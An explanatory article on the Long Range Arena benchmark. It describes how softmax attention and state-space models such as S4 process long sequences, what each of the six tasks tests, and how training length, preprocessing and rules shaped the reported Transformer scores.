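# The Long Range Arena benchmark: softmax attention compared with structured state-space models

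## How attention and state-space models read a long sequence

The Long Range Arena (LRA) is a benchmark of six classification tasks for machine-learning models that process long sequences. The tasks cover nested arithmetic, text and images, with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 elements. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google published it in November 2020, in *Long Range Arena*, to compare versions of the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. They reported that the ordinary Transformer averaged 54.39% on five of the tasks and did no better than guessing on the sixth. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced S4, a model that replaces attention, the Transformer's central operation, with a linear rule for carrying information along the sequence. S4 averaged 80.48% over all six tasks, and a later version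 averaged 86.09%. The Transformer's six-task average is 53.66% if the failed task is counted as 50%, the score expected from guessing.

State-space models outscore Transformers by some thirty points on the Long Range Arena. These scores depend on architecture, but also on how much data a model had, how it was trained, and what the task rewards. Many researchers took the gap as a sign that attention copes badly with long inputs, and the low Transformer scores became a standard reason for proposing other architectures. However, a model may score badly either because it cannot carry out the required computation or because it could but fails to learn it from a few tens of thousands of examples. Telling these two causes apart requires some knowledge of how each model processes a sequence.

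### Tokens, layers and labels

A token is one unit of a model's input, such as a byte of text or a pixel. The sequence length, L, is the number of tokens. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, laid out row by row, gives a sequence of 1,024 tokens in which vertically adjacent pixels are 32 positions apart.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the resulting L vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in L vectors and returns L new ones. One part of the layer moves information between positions, and the rest works on each position separately. Transformers and S4 both have this structure and differ mainly in how they move information between positions. To classify the whole sequence, the model combines the final vectors into one, for instance by averaging them, and uses it to compute a score for each possible label.

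Each training example has one label, however long the sequence is. In Path-X, the longest LRA task, the model must learn which of 16,384 pixels matter and how they relate to each other from a single yes-or-no label per image.

### Softmax attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer around an operation that compares every position with every other. From the vector at each position i, the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using weights that it learns in training. The output at position i is an average of all the values,

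$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{L} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query at i matches the key at j. The softmax function, which is the fraction on the right, turns these raw matches into positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the dot products from growing with the size of the vectors, since very large ones would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the same formula reads

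$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

A layer usually runs several such operations, or heads, side by side, so that different heads can pick out different things.

For a sequence of L tokens, the matrix $QK^{\top}$ has one entry for each pair of positions, or L² in total. That is about a million entries per head for 1,024 tokens and about 268 million for 16,384, so a sequence sixteen times as long needs 256 times as many entries. Tay and colleagues found that increasing the length from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens raised the Transformer's peak memory from 0.85 to 9.48 gigabytes per device and cut its training speed from 8.1 to 1.4 steps per second. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) points out that software can recompute the attention matrix when needed instead of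 storing all of it. This has since solved the memory problem, but the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the sequence length.

There was reason to expect attention to be accurate on long sequences, regardless of how much computation it needs. A recurrent network handles tokens one after another, so a signal from the first token must survive L steps to reach the last, whereas in attention it gets there in one step. Vaswani and colleagues considered this an advantage of their design because shorter paths between distant positions make the dependence between them easier to learn. If path length were the main difficulty, the Transformer should have ranked near the top of a long-range benchmark.

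### Where the order comes from

The attention formula does not use token positions. Shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way, so a classifier that averages the outputs cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A flattened image loses even more, because without order only the number of pixels at each brightness remains. Transformers therefore need a positional encoding, an extra signal that marks each token's position.

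The simplest positional encoding is learned, with one trainable vector for each position that the model adds to the token's vector. Sinusoidal encodings are added in the same way, but a fixed formula computes them. Each pair of coordinates holds the sine and cosine of the position at its own wavelength, from $2\pi$ up to $10{,}000 \cdot 2\pi$. Vaswani and colleagues chose this formula because a shift by a fixed number of positions is then a linear map of the encoding, which they thought would make relative distances easy to learn. Learned and sinusoidal encodings gave nearly identical results in their translation experiments.

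Rotary embedding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed, adds nothing to the token vectors. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Writing $R_i$ for the rotation at position i,

$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j),$$

so the two absolute positions cancel and only the distance between them affects the match. Su and colleagues also list among its properties a dependence between tokens that weakens as they move apart, which gives attention a mild preference for near neighbours. Rotary embedding is now, in the words of Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, "a core component of modern Transformer architectures". It appeared in April 2021, five months after the LRA, so the Transformer scores that everyone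 quotes from the original benchmark come from models without it.

### The linear recurrence and its kernel

A state-space model (SSM) moves information by a different route. In its simplest form it takes a sequence of single numbers $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ and updates a hidden state $x_k$, a vector of N numbers, at each position k:

$$x_k = A x_{k-1} + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k.$$

The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over at each step, B determines how the new input enters the state, and C maps the state to the output $y_k$. Training sets all three. They are the same at every position, which is what "time-invariant" means. For inputs with many channels, S4 runs a separate copy of this recurrence on each channel, then mixes the channels at each position.

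Starting from an empty state and substituting each line into the next gives $x_0 = Bu_0$, then $x_1 = ABu_0 + Bu_1$, then $x_2 = A^2Bu_0 + ABu_1 + Bu_2$. The output is therefore

$$y_k = CB\,u_k + CAB\,u_{k-1} + CA^2B\,u_{k-2} + \dots + CA^kB\,u_0.$$

This is a convolution, a weighted sum over the current and earlier inputs in which each weight depends only on how far back the input lies. The list of weights, called the kernel, is as long as the sequence, and its entry for distance j is $CA^jB$. The fast Fourier transform can apply the kernel to all positions at once in a number of operations proportional to $L \log L$. For 16,384 tokens, that is a few hundred thousand operations, ignoring constant factors, compared with 268 million pairs in attention. Computing the kernel is the hard part when A is a large matrix, and the special form of A used in S4 solved this problem.

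How far back an input can still make a difference depends on A. Let the state be a single number and set B and C to 1, so that the weight at distance j is simply $A^j$:

| A | Weight at distance 50 | at 1,000 | at 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | effectively 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

With A = 0.9, the model loses nearly everything from fifty tokens ago. With A = 0.999, it keeps about 95% of it, but almost nothing across the length of Path-X. If A is above 1, old inputs outweigh new ones; with A = 1.01, the weight at distance 1,000 is about 21,000. A long memory needs A just under 1, and a random starting value is unlikely to fall in that range. When A is a matrix, its eigenvalues take the place of the single number, so one kernel can combine fast and slow decays, and complex eigenvalues also make it oscillate. S4 starts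 training from a particular matrix that makes the kernel fade slowly.

### Weights from content and weights from distance

In a film review, the word "not" may come shortly before "good". An attention head can learn a query that matches "not" whether it occurs three words back or three hundred, and can ignore the words in between. A single SSM layer applies a fixed weight at each distance, so the token 50 positions back gets the same weight in every review, whether it is a decisive word or a comma. A stack of layers recovers some of attention's flexibility, because the nonlinear functions between layers make the network as a whole nonlinear.

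Weighting positions by distance alone seems much better suited to a flattened image. In a 32-pixel-wide image, the pixel 32 positions back is always directly above the current one (except in the top row), regardless of brightness, so a weight tied to that distance can help detect horizontal edges. Attention can represent the same rule through its positional encodings, but it has to learn the rule.

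Later SSMs, the best known being Mamba, let the update depend on the current input. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, credit that change with closing much of the gap to attention on tasks that depend on content, although attention keeps an advantage where a model must retrieve an exact item from its context. The drawback is that a fixed kernel can no longer describe the model, as it could for the SSMs that became known for their LRA results in 2021 and 2022, which were time-invariant.

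### What a model can express and what it learns

*On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2023) argues that the Transformer's failure does not come from an inability of attention to do what an SSM does, and proves that one attention head can reproduce one channel of an SSM. The construction gives every position its own coordinate, removes the influence of content on the queries and keys, and sets the query weights to the logarithms of the kernel's entries. The softmax exponentiates those logarithms, so the attention weights reproduce the kernel. An extra empty token absorbs the leftover weight in each row so that the row sums to one.

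The proof is a limited guide to practice. Logarithms need positive numbers, so a kernel with negative entries requires a second head to subtract. More seriously, the vectors must have L + 1 coordinates, which for Path-X means 16,385, while the models that Zimerman and Wolf trained on the LRA were 64 to 256 wide. Their experiments show more directly that large Transformers have ample capacity to fit the LRA tasks, since these models reached nearly 100% accuracy when the training data included the validation examples. This result does not measure accuracy on unseen examples.

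Tay and colleagues found that most of their models overfitted on the LRA's image task, fitting the training set but doing much worse on the test set, whatever regularisation they tried. Many rules fit 45,000 labelled images, but only some of them also work on new images. Which rule a model learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency its design gives it before it sees any data. An SSM whose kernel fades smoothly with distance starts out favouring rules that give nearby tokens more weight and neighbouring distances similar weights. A Transformer with learned positional encodings starts with almost no bias about which positions are related. Miralles-González and colleagues attribute the Transformer's poor LRA results to the combination of a very expressive architecture, few useful biases, and too little data to make up for them.

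A model's inductive bias also includes the starting values of its weights. Gu and colleagues trained small SSMs to classify images from sequences of pixels, changing only how they initialised A. When A was trained along with the other weights, every version reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but their accuracies on held-out images differed by more than 15 points, about half the gap between Transformers and SSMs on the LRA. The experiments were deliberately simple, with at most 100,000 parameters and no regularisation, so the figure does not carry over directly to the LRA. But the result makes it hard to infer from a difference in test accuracy that two models differ in what they can compute. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes tasks on which Transformers also fit the training data perfectly but make errors on the test data, and attributes this to biases that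 do not match the task.

Training can also supply a bias that the architecture lacks. The LRA's rules require training from scratch, so the weights start at random and the model learns only from the task's labels. Most language models are first pretrained to predict hidden or upcoming tokens. A sequence of a thousand tokens then provides hundreds of training signals about which parts of the input bear on which, whereas a label provides one. Tay and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out because it was expensive and because they thought earlier papers had mixed up its benefits with those of the architecture. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) object that a random start has an inductive bias of its own, which hardly anybody relies on when they use a Transformer in practice.

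## The six tasks and what they were meant to test, 2020

By 2020 researchers had proposed many "efficient Transformers", which avoid computing all L² attention weights. Some, such as Longformer, let each position attend only to a fixed pattern of other positions. Others, such as Linformer, compute a cheaper approximation of the whole attention matrix. Researchers claimed that most of these models matched or beat the ordinary Transformer. Tay and colleagues found these claims hard to compare because each model was tested on a different set of tasks, often chosen without much thought about whether they suited long-range models. Many researchers had also pretrained their models, which made comparison even harder.

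Established benchmarks were poorly suited to comparing how models handle long inputs. In language modelling, where a model predicts the next word, nearby words are so informative that distant ones hardly affect the score. Tay and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models with attention rarely attended more than seven words back. Question answering over long documents usually required a heavily engineered system with pretraining and a separate search component, and most standard tests of language understanding had examples averaging under 100 tokens. Tay and colleagues therefore assembled their own suite, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2021.

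### Long inputs at low cost

The suite had to meet six requirements. Every efficient Transformer had to be able to run every task. Linformer and some others cannot generate text token by token, so all the tasks consist of reading a sequence and giving it a label. The set-up had to be simple, which excluded pretraining and data augmentation (enlarging a training set with altered copies, such as mirrored images). The tasks had to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, their inputs had to be long, and together they had to test different abilities, such as handling nested structure and spatial relations. Finally, researchers without industrial-scale computing had to be able to run the suite.

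It is difficult to build a benchmark that has long inputs but takes little compute to run. Tay and colleagues did it largely by splitting familiar data into very small units. A film review of about 700 words becomes 4,000 tokens when each byte is a token, and a thumbnail photograph becomes 1,024 tokens when each pixel is one. This makes the sequences longer without adding information. Miralles-González and colleagues consider natural language inconvenient for such a benchmark, because it is hard to write a task that takes little compute and also depends on distant text. They would rather use simplified synthetic languages.

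| Task | Source of the data | Tokens per input | Classes | Training examples | Intended skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Generated expressions | up to 2,000 | 10 | 96,000 | Evaluating nested structure |
| Text | IMDb film reviews, as bytes | up to 4,000 | 2 | 25,000 | Building meaning from characters |
| Retrieval | ACL Anthology Network papers, as bytes | 2 × 4,000 | 2 | 147,086 | Compressing documents for matching |
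| Image | CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale | 1,024 | 10 | 45,000 | Recovering two-dimensional layout |
| Pathfinder | Generated drawings | 1,024 | 2 | 160,000 | Tracing a path across an image |
| Path-X | Generated drawings | 16,384 | 2 | 160,000 | The same at sixteen times the length |

The training-set sizes come from *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022), which introduced S5, a successor to S4. Google archived the benchmark's code repository in February 2025, but the datasets remain in use. *Flexformer* (2026), which proposes an efficient Transformer, lists the same sizes for ListOps, Text, Retrieval and Pathfinder, rounded to the nearest thousand.

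### ListOps

Nangia and Bowman (2018) originally designed ListOps to test whether a model can learn to parse nested expressions without being shown the correct structure. Ordinary language tasks could not settle this, because models did well on them without learning any sensible grammar. Each ListOps expression is an operator followed by a list whose items are single digits or other such expressions. The operators are maximum, minimum, median, and sum modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of the sum. The answer is always a single digit, so there are ten classes.

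Tay and colleagues illustrate the task with a short expression:

```
[MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]]
```

The inner lists come first. The minimum of 2 and 3 is 2. Sorting the last list gives 1, 2, 5, 8, 9, so its median is 5. The expression then reduces to the maximum of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 5, and the answer is 5. (The paper's list of operators has MEAN where this example has MIN. That looks like a slip, because the original ListOps has a minimum and no mean.)

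The outer operator is the first token, and its last argument ends just before the closing bracket. A model therefore has to connect the two ends of the sequence, because the answer would be 0 if the first operator were MIN instead of MAX. Tay and colleagues add that a model needs all the tokens to get the example right. It does need them all to be certain of the answer, but many changes to the expression, such as replacing the inner MIN with any of the other three operators, would leave the answer at 5, so a model can often guess correctly from part of the expression. Miralles-González and colleagues later looked at the patterns that models pick up in this task.

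Nangia and Bowman attribute the difficulty to memory. A recurrent network in the middle of an expression has to keep a partial result for every list still open, so its memory load grows with nesting depth. A tree-structured network given the correct parse combines one list at a time, so it holds only one partial result at any point. Their dataset had 90,000 training examples and an average tree depth of 9.6. The tree-structured network reached 98.7% accuracy on it with a state of 128 numbers, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, reached 74.4% with a state of 1,024. Nangia and Bowman had adjusted the dataset to make this gap as large as they could.

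The original ListOps task was designed to be hard because of its deeply nested expressions. Tay and colleagues generated a longer version, with sequences of up to 2,000 tokens, to test nesting and length together. A low score could result from difficulty with either, and the single accuracy figure that papers report does not separate them.

### Text and Retrieval

The Text task is to decide whether an IMDb film review is positive or negative. Tay and colleagues used bytes as tokens to simulate a longer input and to make the model build words from characters and phrases from words. They contrast this task with predicting the next character, which often needs only a short context. After "appl", for example, the next letter is very likely "e". Classifying a whole review seems to require more of the text. Their code truncates reviews at a maximum length and pads shorter ones. For their own results,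 they tried limits of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 bytes and kept the best score.

Tay and colleagues mention in a footnote that models without pretraining score in the high 80s on the Text task's reviews when each token is a word, but in the mid 60s when each token is a character. The reviews and labels are the same, so the drop of about twenty points comes from using smaller tokens. The sequence is several times longer, which may explain part of the drop. But the model must also learn which strings of letters form words, and it has only 25,000 labels to learn from. A low score on Text may therefore mean that a model never learned the words, rather than that it failed to connect distant ones.

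In Retrieval the model reads two scientific papers from the ACL Anthology Network, a collection of computational-linguistics papers, and predicts whether one cites the other. It reads 4,000 bytes of each. The same encoder turns each document into a single vector, $X_1$ for one and $X_2$ for the other, and a small network computes the answer from

$$[X_1,\; X_2,\; X_1 * X_2,\; X_1 - X_2],$$

where the product multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Until this last step the two documents have no contact. If tokens in one paper could attend to tokens in the other, a model could take a phrase from one and search for it in the other without summarising either. Tay and colleagues deliberately prevented this, because they wanted to test how well a model compresses a long text into a representation that is useful for matching. In their Transformer, 4,000 bytes had to fit into 128 numbers.

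Models in the Retrieval task may not use attention between the two documents, so although Tay and colleagues count 8,000 tokens per example, no layer connects two positions more than 4,000 apart. Retrieval therefore doesn't test longer distances than Text, but it does test how well a model can compress each document into a vector.

Later papers have not always described the task correctly. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* describes it as deciding whether two citations are equivalent, and *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) as deciding whether two citations refer to the same publication. Either task would be much easier to solve from surface similarity than predicting whether one paper cites another. The data are less convenient than those of the other tasks because Tay and colleagues could not redistribute the papers. They released only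 identifiers and labels, and users had to extract the text from the original source.

### Image and the cost of flattening

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. For the Image task, Tay and colleagues converted them to greyscale and listed the 32 by 32 pixels row by row. Counting from zero, the pixel in row r and column c gets position

$$p = 32r + c.$$

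When an image 32 pixels wide is flattened row by row, the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ goes to position $32r + c$, so vertical neighbours are 32 positions apart and diagonal ones 31 or 33. In a Path-X image, which is 128 pixels wide, the position is $128r + c$, and vertical neighbours are 128 positions apart. Flattening also places the last pixel of each row directly before the first pixel of the next, although the two are on opposite edges of the image.

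The task is meant to test whether a model can recover the two-dimensional relations between pixels from this one-dimensional list. Tay and colleagues therefore excluded components that would supply those relations. When they made exceptions, the Transformer's accuracy rose from 42.44% to 61.72% with two-dimensional relative positions, and to 75.32% with a small convolutional layer in front. Much of the reason for the low score is thus that the rules exclude such components.

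Tay and colleagues also discarded the order of the 256 brightness levels by treating them as separate symbols, like words in a vocabulary. Nothing in the input marks level 127 as close to level 128, so a model has to learn the order, and the vectors that the Transformer learned reflected it only imperfectly. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, following the preprocessing used for S4, instead enters each pixel as a single real number, so similar shades have similar inputs from the start. The original Transformer scores on Image and the SSM scores that later papers compare with them therefore come from different input formats as well as different architectures.

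A vertical line from top to bottom of the picture spans 992 positions in the list, although its neighbouring pixels touch in the picture. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that long-range dependence can result from the layout of the data and the choice of model. Wei calls the dependence a mirage if a different combination of layout and model removes it and yields a simpler rule that generalises better. In Wei's example, the products of two numbers' binary digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, so that every step of long multiplication uses only a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in the tests. Transformers and Mamba failed on the same grid when the numbers were longer than those in training,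 so the layout alone was not enough.

Wei's description seems to fit the LRA's Image task, though Wei did not study the benchmark. Tay and colleagues cite a convolutional network that reaches 89.21% on greyscale CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Such a network works on the original pixel grid and combines small neighbourhoods layer by layer. Much of the distance between pixels in the Image task therefore comes only from flattening the grid into a list.

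### Pathfinder and Path-X

Pathfinder has a better claim to be a long-range task, because the two points a model must relate can lie far apart in the picture itself. Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, adapted it from psychological experiments on how people trace curves. Each of their 150-by-150-pixel images shows two curved paths made of the same number of dashes, along with several distractor paths a third as long. In a positive image, two small circles mark the ends of one of the longer paths. In a negative image, each of the longer paths has a circle at one end. Both kinds of image contain the same elements, and the area right around a circle looks alike in both. The way to tell them apart is to follow the dashes from one circle and see where they lead.

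Linsley and colleagues made three datasets of a million images each, with paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes. Networks with a single convolutional layer for extracting features did no better than chance on the two datasets with longer paths. Of three residual networks, which are very deep convolutional networks, only the one with 152 layers solved the challenge. Linsley and colleagues' recurrent model solved it with about a thousandth as many parameters. It has one layer of connections that reach across a 15 by 15 neighbourhood, and it applies this layer eight times. With fewer repetitions, it could not handle the longest paths.

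These results qualify what "long-range" means here, because a model with enough local steps can pass information along the path from one circle to the other without a direct connection between them. Attention provides that connection, but comparing the two circles directly does not reveal whether a path joins them. The Transformer still has to group the dashes, and it has only one round of processing per layer, or four in Tay and colleagues' set-up.

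The LRA version shrinks the images to 32 by 32 pixels and has 160,000 training images, compared with the 900,000 that Linsley and colleagues used for each path length. Tay and colleagues generated sets at three levels of difficulty, which differ in path length and the amount of distraction. According to Miralles-González and colleagues, researchers usually train only on the hardest set, although a model can learn the relevant signal faster from the easier ones.

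Path-X repeats the Pathfinder task at 128 by 128 pixels. Tay and colleagues included it to see whether a model that learns Pathfinder would fail on essentially the same problem with a much longer input. Comparing the two tasks isolates length better than any other comparison in the suite, since ListOps, Text and Image differ in content as well as length. But the larger image makes learning harder both because there are sixteen times as many pixels for each yes-or-no label and because vertical neighbours are four times as far apart in the sequence.

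### Required attention span

Tay and colleagues offered one piece of quantitative evidence that their tasks call for distant information. They named it the required attention span and defined it as the mean distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by the attention weights. In the notation of the attention formula, the span of one head on one sequence is

$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} a_{ij}\,|i-j|.$$

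The attention span S is 0 if every token attends only to itself, and close to 10 if every token puts all its attention weight on the token ten places back. For each task, Tay and colleagues averaged S over all the attention modules in their best ordinary Transformer and over 1,000 random validation examples. They described the result as rather high on every task, and concluded that a Transformer must do more than combine local information.

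The conclusion does not follow from the measurement. The span is a property of one trained model, so it records where that model attended, which may be different from where it had to attend. Consider a head that has learned nothing and spreads its weight evenly, with $a_{ij} = 1/L$ everywhere. Its span is

$$S = \frac{L^2-1}{3L} \approx \frac{L}{3},$$

or about 341 positions on Image and 1,333 on a 4,000-byte document. A high span can therefore indicate attention to something far away, or no particular attention to anything. The Transformer scored only 57.46% on Retrieval, where guessing gives 50%, so its attention weights on that task are poor evidence of what a solution requires.

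Flattening the image also inflates the figure. A head that spreads its weight evenly over a pixel and its eight neighbours is as local as possible in the picture, but in an image 32 pixels wide its span is about 22, because six of the nine pixels lie in the rows above and below. In a film review, a span of 22 would cover several words.

Tay and colleagues were aware of part of the problem. In a footnote, they describe the measure as mainly indicating the span a task requires and the relative differences between tasks, based on "a reasonably strong model". They add that a better model might only need to attend over shorter ranges. They are less cautious in the main text, where they recommend the span as a good proxy for how difficult a task is for Transformers.

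Research on graph networks, which pass information between connected nodes, has met the same difficulty. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) finds that a trained model's range approximates the task's range when the model solves the task almost perfectly, but does not give a unique or exact estimate when the model makes errors. It proposes comparing several architectures instead. A task is plausibly long-range if the better models also tend to have longer ranges. If accuracy stops improving at short range, local information probably dominates. Tay and colleagues measured only one model per task, so their figures can't be used for this comparison. A more direct test is to limit how far a model can reach and see whether its accuracy falls, as Miralles-González and colleagues did in 2025 with small convolution kernels.

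## The first scores and the rules for comparing them, 2020 to 2021

Tay and colleagues trained an ordinary Transformer and ten efficient variants on the six tasks. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the Transformer and six of the variants. BigBird lets each token attend to a window of neighbours, some random positions and a few global tokens that connect to the whole sequence. Reformer uses hashing to group similar tokens and computes attention within each group. Performer approximates the softmax without forming the L by L matrix. Local attention cuts the sequence into blocks, and each token attends only within its own block.

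| Model | Five-task average | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 54.39 | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | fail |
| BigBird | 55.01 | 36.05 | 64.02 | 59.29 | 40.83 | 74.87 | fail |
| Longformer | 53.46 | 35.63 | 62.85 | 56.89 | 42.22 | 69.71 | fail |
| Performer | 51.41 | 18.01 | 65.40 | 53.82 | 42.77 | 77.05 | fail |
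| Linformer | 51.36 | 35.70 | 53.94 | 52.27 | 38.56 | 76.34 | fail |
| Reformer | 50.67 | 37.27 | 56.10 | 53.40 | 38.07 | 68.50 | fail |
| Local attention | 46.06 | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 41.46 | 66.63 | fail |

No model scored above 50% on Path-X. Tay and colleagues tried models trained on Path-X from scratch and models that had already learned Pathfinder, but neither worked.

The ordinary Transformer outscored nine of the ten variants. BigBird beat it by 0.62 points, mostly because of its Pathfinder score. In 2020, the benchmark gave no reason to think that softmax attention handled long inputs worse than the alternatives. The same scores became an argument against attention a year later, when S4 averaged 80.48%.

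### Two averages

Tay and colleagues left Path-X out of the average because every model had failed it, so it could not affect the ranking. For the Transformer this gives

$$\frac{36.37+64.27+57.46+42.44+71.40}{5} = \frac{271.94}{5} = 54.39.$$

Once some models could solve Path-X, researchers needed an average over all six tasks, and counted a failure as 50%:

$$\frac{271.94+50}{6} = 53.66.$$

Counting a failure on Path-X as 50% hardly changes the Transformer's average, which is already close to 50%. But a stronger model that averages 80% on the other five tasks drops to 75%, so comparing one model's five-task average with another's six-task average can mislead by several points.

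### How long the models trained

For each task, Tay and colleagues fixed the number of layers, heads and dimensions and used the same settings for every model, because there were too many possible settings to search. They fixed the length of training too, but it varied enormously between tasks. They give it in steps (updates of the weights, each computed from one batch of examples) for three tasks and in epochs (passes over the training set) for Image and Pathfinder. The number of passes is the number of steps times the batch size, divided by the number of training examples. For Retrieval that is

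$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 32}{147{,}086} \approx 1.1.$$

| Task | Layers | Length of training | Examples processed | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 6 | 5,000 steps | 160,000 | 1.7 |
| Text | 6 | 20,000 steps | 640,000 | 25.6 |
| Retrieval | 4 | 5,000 steps | 160,000 | 1.1 |
| Image | 3 | 200 epochs | 9 million | 200 |
| Pathfinder | 4 | 200 epochs | 32 million | 200 |

Tay and colleagues' ListOps settings include no batch size, so the ListOps row assumes 32, the size they used for Text and Retrieval.

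The Transformer trained on most pairs of papers in the Retrieval task once, and on every Pathfinder image 200 times. Its Retrieval score of only 57.46% could equally mean that attention cannot compress a long document or that training stopped before the model had learned much.

Model size also varied. The Image model had three layers, with 64 dimensions for the queries, keys and values, while the Text model had six layers and 512 dimensions. Tay and colleagues searched widely for good Image settings, but they kept those that worked best on average across all the models, which may not have been the best for any one model.

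### A warning and three conditions

Tay and colleagues compared the models using fixed settings and warned that the best performance and the order of the models "may change if we aggressively tune hyperparameters for all models". They described the results as a starting point rather than a final ranking. In the notes to their code, they said they had not prioritized searching for good settings and invited others to submit better ones for existing models.

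They also set three conditions under which researchers proposing a new model could copy the published scores instead of running every model again:

1. The model size stays the same.
2. Nobody pretrains the model.
3. The basic set-up of the task stays the same. Switching from characters to words would break this condition, and so would giving the Image model spatial information.

Tay and colleagues set stricter rules in the code repository. They forbid changes to the embedding size, the hidden dimensions or the number of layers, and allow a new model at most 10% more parameters than the Transformer. Researchers may use other settings if they rerun the older models themselves. The repository lists outside submissions in a separate table to discourage people from competing for the top of the leaderboard. Two of these submissions, IGLOO and Temporal Latent Bottleneck, score about 82% on Text,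 nearly 18 points above the Transformer.

Neither version covers the length of training, the learning rate or dropout (a regularisation method that switches off random parts of the network during training). A researcher could, for example, train a new model for four times as many steps, meet all three conditions, and publish its score beside the Transformer's from 2020.

### Fitting the training images

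Tay and colleagues published both training and test accuracy for Image, which lets readers investigate why the scores were low. The Transformer classified 69.45% of the training photographs correctly and 42.44% of the test photographs, a gap of 27 points.

Linformer reached 97.23% accuracy on the training photographs but only 38.56% on the test photographs. It had ample capacity to fit the training set, whereas a model too small to represent a good solution should do badly on both sets. Synthesizer, another of the variants, had a similar pattern, with 97.31% and 41.61%. Sparse Transformer had the best test score, 44.24%, but a training accuracy of just 66.74%, so fitting more of the training set did not help these models with new images.

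The ordinary Transformer is a slightly less clear case, because it misclassified 30% of the training photographs and perhaps a larger model would have fitted them. But the version with a small convolutional layer in front scored 75.32% on the test photographs, six points higher than the original scored on its training photographs. The layer's 3 by 3 filters add little capacity and mainly build in the assumption that adjacent pixels are related.

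Two-dimensional relative positions raised the Transformer's score by 19 points, to 61.72%, by giving it information about the image's layout. The convolutional layer raised the score more, but the reason is harder to identify because the layer also replaced the embedding that treated brightness levels as unrelated symbols. Both results still suggest that the Transformer lacked a suitable inductive bias more than it lacked capacity.

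The Transformer did learn part of the pixel grid from the 45,000 labelled photographs, though they were evidently too few for it to make good use of the grid. Tay and colleagues found that its positional vectors were more similar for pixels closer together in the picture, and that this held better vertically than horizontally.

### The Transformer scores of 2021

Within about a year, three papers proposing efficient variants of the Transformer reported new scores for the ordinary Transformer. *Nyströmformer* (2021) approximates the attention matrix from a small number of landmark positions, each an average over a segment of the sequence. *Luna* (2021) adds a short extra sequence that gathers information from the whole input and then passes it back. *Long-Short Transformer* (Zhu, Ping and colleagues, 2021) combines attention to nearby tokens with attention to a compressed version of the whole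 input.

| Source of the Transformer score | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Five-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| *Nyströmformer* | 37.10 | 65.02 | 79.35 | 38.20 | 74.16 | 58.77 |
| *Luna* | 37.11 | 65.21 | 79.14 | 42.94 | 71.83 | 59.24 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 37.13 | 65.35 | 82.30 | – | – | – |

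Retrieval scores rose by more than twenty points in all three papers, while ListOps and Text scores changed by about one point at most. In *Nyströmformer*, Image fell and Pathfinder rose, and the changes on the four tasks other than Retrieval sum to zero, so the whole increase in its average comes from Retrieval.

*Luna* gives the clearest explanation of the Transformer's 21.7-point gain on Retrieval. It found that models had not converged on this task after 5,000 steps, so it trained them for 20,000. At the original batch size, this is 4.4 passes over the data instead of 1.1. It also tuned the learning rate and dropout, so the number of steps was not the only change. However, it did the same tuning on the other four tasks, and the Transformer gained less than a point on each. Longer training therefore probably accounts for most of the gain on Retrieval.

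A larger model can't explain the higher score. The Transformer in *Nyströmformer* scored 79.35% with two layers and 64 dimensions, compared with four layers and 128 dimensions in 2020. It also averaged the final vectors of all the tokens, whereas Tay and colleagues had used the vector of one special classification token. But averaging isn't needed for a high score, since Zhu and colleagues got 82.30% using the small model with the classification token.

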